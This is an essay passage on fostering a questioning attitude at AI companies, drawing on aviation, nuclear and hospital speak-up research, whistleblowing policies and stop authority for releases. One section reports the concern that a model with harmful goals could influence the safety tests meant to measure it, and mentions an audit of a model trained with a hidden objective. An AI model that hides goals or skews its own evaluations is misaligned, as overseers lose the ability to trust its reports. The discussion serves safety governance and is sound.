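The company's own threshold may also be too high for the public, just as the employee's is too high for the company. If other people would bear most of the harm and the company would lose only $100 million, it gains from stopping only when the chance of harm is above 4%.

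A company could not use these figures as a rule, because nobody can tell a 0.4% chance of a fault from a 0.1% chance by looking at a test result. But even with different figures, a doubt can justify a stop when the person who has it thinks that everything is probably fine. NASA's managers wanted much more than such a doubt from Thiokol's engineers.

### The colleague who questions everything

If an engineer objects to every launch, the company learns nothing new when he objects to the next one, because he would have objected anyway. This doesn't necessarily mean that he has too much of a questioning attitude or that colleagues may ignore him.

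Kroll and colleagues take a kinder view of such people and recommend involving "curmudgeons" who dwell on the worst case, because technology companies are prone to optimism. This advice fits the narrower reading of the definition if the company judges each objection by its content. "This test has never worked on long conversations" is worth checking, whoever raises it and however many objections came before. "Something will go wrong" is worth checking only if the person objecting can add what they have noticed or what would reassure them. If they can't name any result that would satisfy them, they are being contrarian. Even so, the company should probably look at a sample of their past objections before deciding that they are always wrong.

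### When seniority answers the question

A junior engineer asks why the score has dropped, and the head of testing replies that she has seen this many times and the counting software is the cause. This may be a good answer, because experience is evidence and deference to expertise is one of Weick and Sutcliffe's five habits.

A questioning attitude applies regardless of rank. Sedaoui wants colleagues to question each other even when one of them is a recognised expert, and says a precondition is that staff may discuss and improve on their supervisors' decisions. The junior engineer could ask the head of testing how she knows that the counting software caused the drop this time. If she replies that running last month's model through the software would show the same drop, anyone can check her answer. If she only repeats that she has seen it before, the conversation ends because she is senior,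 and the question goes unanswered.

### False alarms that wear a team out

If a company stopped whenever the chance of a fault was 0.4%, it would find nothing in 249 out of every 250 stops. The 250 stops would take 500 days and cost $1 billion, which is what the one accident they prevented would have cost. Few teams would keep stopping this often for long.

*Beyond Fear* (Schneier, 2003) argues that security systems that often act when they shouldn't are "almost always more trouble than they're worth". That seems too strong when a missed fault is 250 times as bad as a stop, but this comparison assumes that people respond to the 250th alarm as carefully as to the first, and they probably won't.

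Sedaoui cites a case from David Woods, a safety researcher at Ohio State University. An operator stops production because he is unsure whether a process is safe, and the company investigates and finds nothing wrong. Woods asks how the company will respond to the next request to stop. If managers treat the first stop as lost production, the operator's colleagues will learn to wait until they are certain something is wrong. Sedaoui advises rewarding doubts that helped safety and not punishing those that turned out to be unfounded.

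This protects the operator but does not reduce the team's fatigue. Cheaper checks would help with that. If an afternoon's work costs $20,000 and can rule out a fault, it is worth doing even when the chance of a fault is only 0.002%. The company can then keep the two-day stop for doubts that remain after the check. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts works in roughly this way. If the same test keeps raising false alarms, somebody should repair it, but the company should be careful about simply making it less sensitive.

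### Questioning an AI system's analysis

AI systems produce a growing share of the work that staff need to question. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. GRC Report's *Anthropic's Latest Findings Point to a Growing Governance Challenge Inside AI Development* concludes that reviewing AI-generated work may become a tighter constraint than producing it.

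Anthropic disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively in the model's own safety testing, to debug the test software, analyse the results and fix problems. The company warned that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand", and that a model with harmful goals could influence the tests meant to measure it. Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of such goals. That judgement presumably rested partly on tests that the model had helped to repair. A review, *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, complains that most of the system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision, even where people had noticed something strange.

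Experiments suggest that people can easily trust an AI's work too much. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reviews studies in which people relied on an AI system more when its answers took more effort to check, and in which explanations could increase their reliance whether or not the system was right. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people given an AI-written explanation accepted more of the AI's answers than people given only the source document, and also missed more of its errors. They did not rate the explanation as more trustworthy than the document, but they trusted the AI more. Another aid, which did not recommend an answer, tended to make people rely on the AI too little.

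Trust can also form quickly. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried a system that summarises research literature. Afterwards, 35% reported high trust in its output without any human checking, while 30% reported low trust. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), 11 of 15 researchers never developed lasting trust in their AI tools and had to keep re-establishing it by checking. However, they were thinking aloud as they worked, which may have made them more careful than an engineer facing a launch deadline.

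The nuclear definition is hard to apply to AI-written analysis because it relies heavily on people noticing anomalies. In one study from the review of coding assistants, 22 professional analysts checked an AI's work. They started with the steps the AI had taken, and when something looked wrong, they checked whether the results made sense. An AI-written summary can hide anomalies. If it describes a fall in the refusal rate from 98% to 91% as "within the usual variation", the engineer who reads it may never question the fall.

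Staff therefore need some questions that they ask even when nothing surprises them. An engineer could write down what result she expects, and why, before she opens the AI's analysis. In experiments, people relied less on wrong AI answers when they had to work on the problem before seeing the AI's solution, although this took them more effort. She could also pick some raw results at random and recalculate the figures herself.

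A good record is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the AI's last sixty summaries were all correct. If each summary was equally likely to contain an error, that record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of almost 5%. To rule out a rate above 0.4%, the engineer would need about 750 correct summaries in a row, and someone would have to check every one.

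## Whether questioning can be trained

Companies can teach engineers routines, such as writing down the result they expect before opening an AI's analysis. Teaching people to challenge someone more senior is harder. Airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals have all tried it, and hospitals have run many of the controlled studies of whether it works.

### Teaching a crew to challenge its captain

In 1979, NASA held a conference about commercial airline crashes. The agency's researchers had found that more than 60 accidents to American jets between 1968 and 1976 involved failures in skills such as decision-making and leadership (Flight Safety Australia, *Red Alert*, 2006). In the early 1980s, airlines began to teach crew resource management (CRM), which trains a crew to use everything its members know, including what a junior member might hesitate to tell the captain.

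A course usually starts with a lecture or small-group discussion about how a good crew behaves. The crew then practises in a realistic simulator and discusses its performance with a facilitator afterwards, often using a video. Some airlines train pilots and cabin crew together. *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations* describes a New Zealand study in which joint sessions on in-flight emergencies were particularly good at breaking down barriers between the two groups.

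Captains learn to brief the crew before a flight on the plan, the likely problems and each person's role, and to ask them to speak up if anything looks wrong. First officers learn to challenge the captain in increasingly direct steps. In one common sequence, a first officer who thinks the aircraft is too low asks whether the captain has noticed, then says what will happen if they continue, then tells the captain to climb, and finally takes the controls. The challenge starts gently so that the captain can correct the mistake without embarrassment, then becomes too blunt to miss.

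Hospitals have adopted shorter versions. The Society of Hospital Medicine (2025) recommends a script called CUS, in which a nurse first says that she is concerned, then that she is uncomfortable, and finally that there might be a safety issue.

Under the two-challenge rule, someone whose concern gets no response has to raise it a second time, and the colleague being challenged has to acknowledge it. If the answer still isn't good enough, the challenger goes to a supervisor and, if necessary, further up. *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule*, guidance from the American health research agency AHRQ, adds that any team member should have the power to stop the work over an essential safety breach.

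At an AI company's launch review, an engineer might say that the refusal rate has fallen by seven points and she doesn't know why. If the chair moves on, she says she still can't explain the drop and thinks the launch should wait. If that fails, she calls someone outside the product group who can delay the launch. Everyone in the room knows these steps are the rule, so repeating herself doesn't make her look stubborn. Thiokol's engineers reached only the second step on the night before *Challenger*'s launch.

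### Routines before the work starts

Sedaoui lists pre-job briefings, the one-minute stop and self-checks among the practices that support a questioning attitude. The US Department of Energy's handbook on human performance (2009) describes similar routines. In a pre-job briefing, the crew names the task's critical steps and asks how somebody could get each one wrong, what the worst result would be, what would prevent it, and what happened on previous jobs. On arrival, each worker spends a minute looking for anything that differs from the briefing. The self-check has four parts: stop, think, act and review. For example, a worker pauses before touching a valve, confirms that it is the right one and what should happen when it turns, turns it, then checks the result and stops work if it isn't what they expected.

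An engineer could do the same in five minutes before a safety test. She would confirm which version of the model she is testing, write down the score she expects, and agree with a colleague on what result would make them stop.

The pre-mortem, devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, is for whole projects. For a model launch, it would go like this:

1. The team reads the launch plan.
2. The leader announces that it is six months later and the launch has been a disaster.
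3. Everyone spends a few minutes alone, writing down why.
4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, until the team has heard them all.
5. The team decides which reasons to act on, changes the plan and makes somebody responsible for each change.

In a pre-mortem, everyone's task for half an hour is to find faults, so nobody seems disloyal for doing it. This resembles the assigned dissent that Nemeth found unhelpful, but participants give their own reasons instead of arguing a case they may not believe.

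The evidence for pre-mortems is thin. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave longer and more specific explanations of an event when told it had definitely happened than when told it was only possible. The experiments did not test whether the explanations were correct, although popular accounts often say that this kind of exercise makes people 30% better at identifying the causes of future outcomes. In 2010, Klein and two colleagues asked people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and found that a pre-mortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than other kinds of critique did. Losing confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but people might lose confidence in a good plan too.

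Other exercises show people a fault and record what they do. Schmutz, Grande and Sax (2022), in *U Can't Touch This*, had anaesthesia teams treat a manikin twice while a doctor who was in on the experiment deliberately broke minor hygiene rules. Between the two sessions, one group received information about hygiene. The other received the same information, discussed what stops people from speaking up, and learned a simple formula for speaking up. The design separates people who keep quiet because they don't know the rule from those who know it and still keep quiet.

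### Four kinds of result

Training can have four kinds of result. People may like it, learn from it, behave differently at work, or have fewer accidents. People can easily like a course that achieves none of the other three, and whether they liked it is the easiest result to measure.

*Does crew resource management training work?* (Salas and colleagues, 2006) used this scheme to review 28 evaluations from aviation, medicine, shipping, nuclear power and the offshore oil industry. Trainees generally liked CRM, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed. The review could not establish whether CRM had made anyone safer, although airlines had been teaching it for over two decades.

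Later evidence on behaviour is more encouraging. *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) combined 20 studies from acute health care. Trainees rated the courses 4.25 out of 5 on average. The effect was 1.05 standard deviations on knowledge, 1.25 on behaviour and only 0.22 on attitudes. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.25 means the average trainee behaved better than about 89% of the people in the comparison. A 2008 meta-analysis led by Paul O'Connor also found a large effect on behaviour.

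But O'Dea and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether patients did better or whether the effects lasted, and they called for stronger study designs and better measures. An effect of 1.25 is also suspiciously large for a training course. Some of it may come from observers scoring the behaviour the course had just taught.

### Fewer deaths in veterans' hospitals

The best-known evidence on the fourth kind of result comes from US veterans' hospitals. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had started a training programme based on CRM with 34 that had not yet started.

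Each hospital prepared for two months and then closed its operating rooms for a day, so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They practised challenging each other when they saw a risk. Afterwards, the hospital had to hold briefings before operations and debriefings after them, using checklists. Trainers interviewed and coached the staff by telephone four times over the following year.

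Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18% in the hospitals with the programme. They fell by 7% in the others, which could have been chance. When the researchers compared hospitals with similar starting points, the decline was about 50% greater with the programme than without it. (*Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a later review, misreports this as a fall of almost 50% in deaths.)

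Regional directors had ranked the available dates by how ready their hospitals were, so the hospitals did not enter the programme at random. The hospitals that went first also started with a higher death rate, 17 per 1,000 operations against 15, and both groups finished at 14. Some of the improvement may have been a return to normal after a bad year. Matching the hospitals by their earlier death rates reduces this problem, but it can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as how keen the managers were.

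The researchers also found 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations for every extra quarter in the programme. This is consistent with more training preventing more deaths, but the pattern may partly reflect which hospitals were willing to start early, since the hospitals with four quarters of training were not the same ones as those with one.

If the programme did save lives, speaking up may not have been the main reason. The researchers suspect that the briefings mattered most, and most of the staff's examples are undramatic. During briefings, surgical teams discovered that a patient was taking blood-thinning drugs or still needed clearance for a heart condition, or that they would need more equipment. Staff could raise these problems without defying a surgeon because the briefing gave them a set time to ask questions. It is easier for a company to introduce a meeting like this than to make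 its staff braver.

Other studies of surgical deaths are less encouraging. According to *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, Forse and colleagues saw deaths fall from 2.7% to 1% nine months after team training, then rise to 1.5% a year later. In a randomised trial by Duclos and colleagues, deaths fell about as much without the training as with it. Looking only at the trained group would have suggested that the training worked. But the trial was imprecise, and its results are compatible with training having cut the odds of death by 62% or raised them by 72%, relative to the comparison group.

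### A workshop that made no difference

Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues tested speaking up more directly in *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016). They randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions to take a 50-minute workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each gave participants a reason to object. The workshop made no significant difference in any of the three cases. Only 25% of participants challenged the fellow anaesthetist, according to O’Donovan and McAuliffe’s *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (2020).

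With only about 35 people in each group, the researchers had a good chance of detecting a rise from 25% to about 56%, but would probably have missed a rise to 40%. The trial is therefore strong evidence against a dramatic effect but only weak evidence against a modest one. A company might still be very pleased with a rise to 40%, especially from a 50-minute workshop.

The participants' comments afterwards may be more useful than the headline result. The obstacles they mentioned most were uncertainty about the problem, stereotypes about others on the team, knowing the other person, respect for experience, and the repercussions they expected. They also said that knowing the other person could help. A script can help people word an objection, but those who aren't sure there is a problem, or who expect to suffer for mentioning it, need a different kind of help.

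Other trials had mixed results. *Simulation-based education to train learners to "speak up" in the clinical environment* (Oner, Fisher and Atallah, 2018) found no difference in speaking-up scores in a randomised trial of simulation training for maternity nurses. In *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017), trainee anaesthetists who were taught specific ways to challenge a supervisor's decision did better in a simulated emergency than trainees who had received only general teamwork training.

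The reviews show the same split. O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed 14 attempts in health care to improve speaking up or psychological safety, the belief that a team won't punish members who speak up. The results were mixed, and many studies relied on self-reports. In one, 78% of participants said after a course that they were better able to question people in authority. The number of near misses and serious events that needed investigation also fell markedly, which the study treated as evidence that the course worked. The hospital might have become safer, but recorded near misses would also fall if people reported less.

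Chen, Wu and Kang (2023), in *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up*, combined 11 studies and found that training made nurses more likely to speak up but didn't improve their attitudes or confidence. The training may have helped by teaching them what to say. If this is right, a company can train people to speak up without making them feel bolder.

### Why training sometimes works

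The successful programmes tended to teach something specific and give people time to practise it. Chen and colleagues found that structured content, several teaching methods and enough time were critical. Experience may matter too. In an earlier study, some of the Boston researchers taught trainee anaesthetists the two-challenge rule, which improved how they spoke up. The later workshop did not improve how established anaesthetists spoke up, and they had spent years learning what happens to people who object.

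Training also targets different steps, such as noticing a problem or speaking up about it. Haffner, Mahling and colleagues (2017), in *Improved recognition of ineffective chest compressions*, found that brief CRM training made people better at recognising when a colleague was doing chest compressions badly. Recognising the problem won't necessarily lead them to correct the colleague.

The evidence is stronger for combining training with changes to procedures. McCulloch and colleagues, in *Combining Systems and Teamwork Approaches* (2017), studied 453 operations in five British hospitals, some before and some after a four-month programme. Teamwork training alone improved communication and the use of checklists, but not the technical quality of the surgery. Combining it with redesigned procedures improved nearly everything they measured. Each hospital tried only one programme, so differences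 between the hospitals could explain some of these results. But the veterans' hospitals had also changed their procedures, while people returned from the Boston workshop to the same operating rooms and rules.

The evidence for training leaders is weaker than people often suggest. O'Donovan and McAuliffe recommend visible support from leaders, and several of the more successful programmes had it. In one, nurses watched videos of senior staff saying that they expected nurses to speak up, then made plans for doing so, and their speaking-up scores rose. But in another programme, junior doctors watched senior doctors describe how they had struggled to speak up as interns, and the junior doctors' behaviour did not improve. In *Power and conflict* (Friedman, Hayter and Everett, 2015), a senior anaesthetist made scripted wrong decisions in either an overbearing or an inclusive manner. The manner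 made no significant difference to how well trainees challenged the decisions.

This experiment doesn't show that leaders are unimportant, because an hour with an actor can't reproduce years of watching how a real boss treats people who object. Leaders probably do matter, since a workshop can give an employee better words, but she will still lose standing for a mistaken objection if the people who control her pay and promotion behave as before. In *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues similarly described CRM training as one element of an organisation's strategy for managing error.

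A sensible programme at an AI company would therefore start with the launch procedure, for example by adding a briefing in which every reviewer has to name one thing they can't explain. It would then train the people who run those meetings together with the people who attend them. I expect a stand-alone workshop would do little.

### A planted flaw

Kroll and colleagues complain that work on AI safety often consists of "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". A briefing before every launch could become one of them unless the company checks that it changes what people do. It could do this by planting a flaw in the evaluation report that reviewers read before a release, then recording who notices, who says so and what happens next.

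In a related exercise published in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model. Three teams found it. The exercise tested whether people can find a fault when asked to look for one, whereas a planted flaw would test whether they look without being asked.

Two or three people from outside the product group could organise the exercise, with the approval of an executive who isn't involved in the launch. They would tell all staff that such exercises will happen a few times a year, but not when. They would keep the correct report, and no launch could go ahead until the reviewers had read and approved it.

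The flaw has to be important and possible to find. Suppose the company requires a refusal rate of at least 90%, and the report's summary gives it as 97%. An appendix shows that the model answered 61 of the 500 harmful requests, so the true rate is about 88%. The organisers first give the report to ten colleagues who won't take part, tell them it contains an error and give them an hour to find it. If fewer than eight do, the flaw is too obscure, and a reviewer who misses it is not much at fault.

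Reviewers submit written comments before they meet, so the organisers can see what each person noticed before anyone senior spoke. After the meeting, an organiser asks each reviewer privately whether anything looked odd. The organiser reveals the flaw only afterwards, to avoid hindsight bias.

| Step | What to record | Likely remedy if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Written comments and private answers | Clearer reports; practice in checking figures |
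| Saying so | Whom the reviewer told, when and how plainly | Scripts; a fixed time for doubts; no penalty for being wrong |
| Response | Whether the listener acknowledged the concern and asked for a check | Training for the people who run the meetings |
| Result | Whether anyone delayed the launch until the check was complete | Clearer authority to stop |

Suppose 40 reviewers take part over several exercises. Sixteen notice the flaw, six mention it, and only two get anyone to check it. Teaching people to read reports more carefully might help the 24 who missed the flaw, but it wouldn't help the ten who noticed it and kept quiet. If the company trained those ten to speak up without changing how people in its meetings respond, most of them would probably fail to get the flaw checked, as did four of the six who mentioned it.

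To find out whether training helps, the company could train half of its review groups first and run the exercise before training the rest. As Schmutz and colleagues did, it should give the waiting groups a different session, here on the statistics of safety tests, so that the effect of training people to speak up can be separated from the effect of technical knowledge. The company would need about 90 reviewers in each half to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share who object, and more if reviewers influence each other, as people in the same meeting do. A small company would have to collect results over several years or share them with others.

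The company could also give some reviewers the full report and others an AI-written summary. If hardly anyone questions the summary, better training in speaking up should not be the first step.

Managers should see only totals, not the names of people who missed the flaw or kept quiet. Otherwise staff will treat the exercise as a trap and learn to worry about themselves. The people who run the meetings are the exception. The group can already see how they responded, so the organisers should discuss it with them afterwards.

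The biggest danger is that someone mistakes a real anomaly for part of the exercise. The company therefore needs a rule that staff treat every anomaly as real until the organisers say otherwise. It should also keep planted flaws out of live security alarms, where even a few minutes spent wondering whether an alarm is a drill could be harmful.

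## From raising a concern to stopping a release

In the invented exercise with a planted flaw, ten of the sixteen reviewers who noticed the flaw kept quiet, and only two of the six who mentioned it got anyone to check. Companies that want a "speak-up culture" often run together three conditions:

- An employee feels able to raise a concern.
- The company doesn't punish her for it afterwards.
- The concern can change what the company does.

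A company can meet one of these without the others. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring, months before the break-in at Hugging Face, evidently felt able to speak. But they told the *New York Times*, in a passage Marcus reproduces, that OpenAI added no security measures in response. Similarly, NASA launched *Challenger* even though Thiokol's engineers had spoken up the night before.

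### Feeling able to speak

Much of the research on the first condition comes from Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard. In the 1990s she joined a study of medication errors in eight units at two hospitals. Staff answered a questionnaire on how well their unit worked together, and investigators counted the errors they could detect. Edmondson expected the better teams to make fewer errors, but they had higher detected error rates. Some units had about ten times the rate of others.

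She suspected that the better teams were more willing to talk about their mistakes, not that they made more of them. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the questionnaire results then observed the units and interviewed their staff. He found that people discussed mistakes openly in some units and feared blame in others. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by detected errors.

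The 1996 study covered only eight units, too few to settle the matter, and it could not measure errors that nobody detected. But it gives managers a good reason not to treat a low number of reports as a sign of safety, because an AI company whose staff reported forty anomalies last year may be safer than one whose staff reported four.

Edmondson's 1999 study looked at 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. It measured psychological safety by asking team members questions such as whether colleagues held mistakes against them and whether it was easy to ask for help. Teams with more psychological safety did more of what Edmondson called learning behaviour, such as asking for feedback, discussing errors and trying new methods. People outside the teams who received their work also rated these teams' performance higher. Learning behaviour statistically accounted for the link between psychological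 safety and performance. A team's confidence in its own ability did not predict learning behaviour once psychological safety was taken into account.

The study mostly compared teams at one point in time, so some of the influence may run the other way, since a team that does well can more easily be relaxed about mistakes. It also provides little evidence about severe accidents, because badly run furniture projects don't cause them. Its most useful finding for an AI company may be that psychological safety varied a lot between teams with the same employer. An engineer can be frank with the four people who run safety tests with her but silent in a launch review with two vice-presidents, and a company-wide average would not reveal the difference.

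Fear of formal reporting is a separate problem. On its campaign page *AI Companies*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, quotes staff from an anonymous survey. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the company's whistleblowing procedures. Another expected that using them would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers were automatically told who had taken the training on how to report. These are a few people's remarks, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. But if the second employee's expectation is typical, a promise not to dismiss people who report would do little to reassure staff.

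### What protects people afterwards

The AI industry's best-known legal obstacle to speaking out was OpenAI's exit agreement. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, risking shares that AIWI puts at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. According to a forum post cited by AIWI, the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees. After journalists reported the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and said it would release former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual.

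That July, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before going to a regulator. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop staff from doing so. In October it became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found the policy vague and pointed out that reports went through the legal team, whose job was to defend the company.

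In January 2026 OpenAI replaced that three-page policy with a thirteen-page one. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the new version gives a compliance team the central role and makes AI safety a separate category, with examples such as a breach of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two working days and give an update within 30 days. In cases of retaliation, discrimination or harassment, it checks on the employee again 30 to 45 days after closing the case. But the policy describes no way to appeal, and AIWI could not tell how independent the compliance team is from the legal department and executives. It is also unclear whether an employee could enforce the policy's ban on retaliation in court if the retaliation was not already illegal.

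Less is public about the other companies. Before OpenAI's revision, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, sent companies a questionnaire. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all replied that the staff who handle whistleblowing reports could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. Anthropic said its agreements with staff contained no clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns, while the other two reported clauses that limit only public disclosure. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also reported a set procedure for investigating retaliation claims. None of the three said its policy specified a remedy for victims, such as compensation or reinstatement. These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders could not read most of the policies. Anthropic has since published one on breaches of its Responsible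 Scaling Policy.

Laws in some places now set minimum protections for employees who raise concerns. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier model developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

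| Policy or law | When the reporter hears back | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2026 | Acknowledgement in 2 working days, update within 30 days | No stated appeal |
| Google DeepMind, by its own account | Acknowledgement in 7 days, update in 30, outcome in 90 | Outsiders can't read the full policy |
| California's SB 53 | Monthly updates from large developers | Protects only staff who work on the most serious safety risks |
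| EU Whistleblower Directive | Acknowledgement in 7 days, feedback within 3 months | Covers breaches of EU law, not every danger |

None of this would help much with the doubts that a questioning attitude produces. SB 53 protects people who report a concern only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, or that it has broken the law. The engineer with the odd cyberattack score believes only that something might be wrong, and probably thinks that everything is fine. With the invented costs used earlier, a 0.4% chance of a serious fault justified stopping a launch, but a court would be very unlikely to call that reasonable cause. The company itself therefore has to protect people who raise this kind of doubt.

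SB 53 also protects only reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to act. It does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist or an outside research group. The EU directive allows public disclosure, but mainly as a last resort, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

### What happened to people who spoke

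AIWI has also collected 22 cases of insiders at AI and large technology companies who raised concerns, six under their own names and sixteen anonymously through journalists. All six named people tried internal channels first, and AIWI says that each case led to some change at the company. Three of the six founded organisations that work to hold AI companies to account, and one still works for the company they criticised. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed.

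This record probably overstates how often raising a concern gets results. AIWI chose its 22 cases from more than 70 and didn't ask the companies for their side, and a person whose warning went nowhere is less likely to become a known case. The record may also overstate the personal harm that comes from raising a concern, because an employee whose concern is fixed within days never becomes a whistleblower.

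AIWI quotes a finding by the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn and colleagues that people who reported internally accounted for over 90% of retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This figure needs the same caution, because it doesn't show that going straight to a regulator is safer. Most people try their employer first, including three-quarters of those who received awards from the US financial regulator in one year, so people who reported internally would make up most retaliation cases even if internal reports were no riskier than external ones.

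Anonymity offers some protection, though less than people may expect. In one of the anonymous cases, from February 2026, OpenAI's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages and email, and used it to work out which employees had seen information that later appeared in the press.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The hardest recent case to judge is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

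OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, which it called a breach of trust. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published details.

The researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's and from each other's. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was told, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says that communicating with METR was his job. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR. Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies, says that the executive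 had given her access for recruiting and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable to human monitors, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, a letter from twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones. The company reportedly found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, METR's partner in the investigation. Disappearing messages could conceal a leak, but many people who work on security use them habitually. The researchers deny sharing confidential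 information with anyone outside the company.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this who is right. It would help to apply Johnston's substitution test by considering whether another careful employee in Korbak's position would have communicated with METR in the same way. The three say OpenAI was writing its rules for the investigation as it went along. If so, many of their colleagues might have done the same, and the just-culture remedy would be to write a clearer rule. If OpenAI gave them a clear written instruction and they ignored it, dismissal would be easier to defend.

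Similar disputes had arisen before. *OpenAI #8*, a newsletter from 2024, covers Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal. OpenAI said he had leaked information. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for comment, and that part of the real reason for his dismissal was a memo he had sent the board about weak security. In February 2026, CNN (2026) summarised a report that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, on the grounds that she had discriminated against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

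Even if OpenAI is right in all of these cases, it may still have a problem, because staff see a colleague who raised concerns leave, hear a reason they can't check, and draw their own conclusions about what is safe to say. A company can't always publish personnel files, but it could let someone its executives don't control, such as a retired judge, review the dismissal of anyone who has recently raised a safety concern and tell staff whether the evidence supports the stated reason. It could also check whether it treats employees the same way when they are equally careless with information for commercial reasons.

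### Who can stop a release

An employee who speaks freely and keeps her job may still have no effect. The third condition depends on stop authority. A statement that "anyone can stop the launch" means little until the company decides exactly what they can stop, for how long, and who can restart it.

Toyota's assembly lines are the classic example of how a worker's concern can stop production. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord, which calls a team leader. The line keeps moving unless the car reaches the end of that work station before the leader has fixed the problem, in which case it stops automatically. The worker doesn't need to be certain or get permission before pulling the cord, and most pulls cause little disruption. It is also important that an unresolved problem stops the line by default, without anyone having to make a further decision.

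A frontier AI company could copy this in three stages. Any engineer could hold a launch for a few hours while someone competent looked at her concern. The head of safety could extend the hold until a specified check was complete. The chief executive or the board could overrule the head of safety, but only in writing and with reasons. That last rule prevents what happened with *Challenger*, where the people with final authority never heard that anyone had objected, although it doesn't prevent them from making a bad decision.

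Companies already have the top stage. Since September 2024, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has had the power to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. But a board committee can only use this power if it hears about a problem, and its members don't work closely with the people who run the tests. The lower stages would bring the engineer's odd score to the committee's attention.

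### Safety staff with their own budget

A head of safety who stops a launch annoys the people who run the product. If one of them can dismiss her or controls her budget, she will stop launches less often than she should. The shuttle programme controlled the budget of NASA's safety staff before the loss of *Columbia*. Kroll and colleagues therefore want safety staff in dedicated high-level roles.

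AI companies have often let their safety and ethics teams weaken. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a cycle at technology companies. Executives set up such a team, lose interest as commercial pressures grow, and gradually cut its funding. When idealistic members of the team complain in public, the company breaks it up and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

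OpenAI's Superalignment team fits much of this description. In July 2023 the company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything like this amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. By the time of the report, the team's two leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

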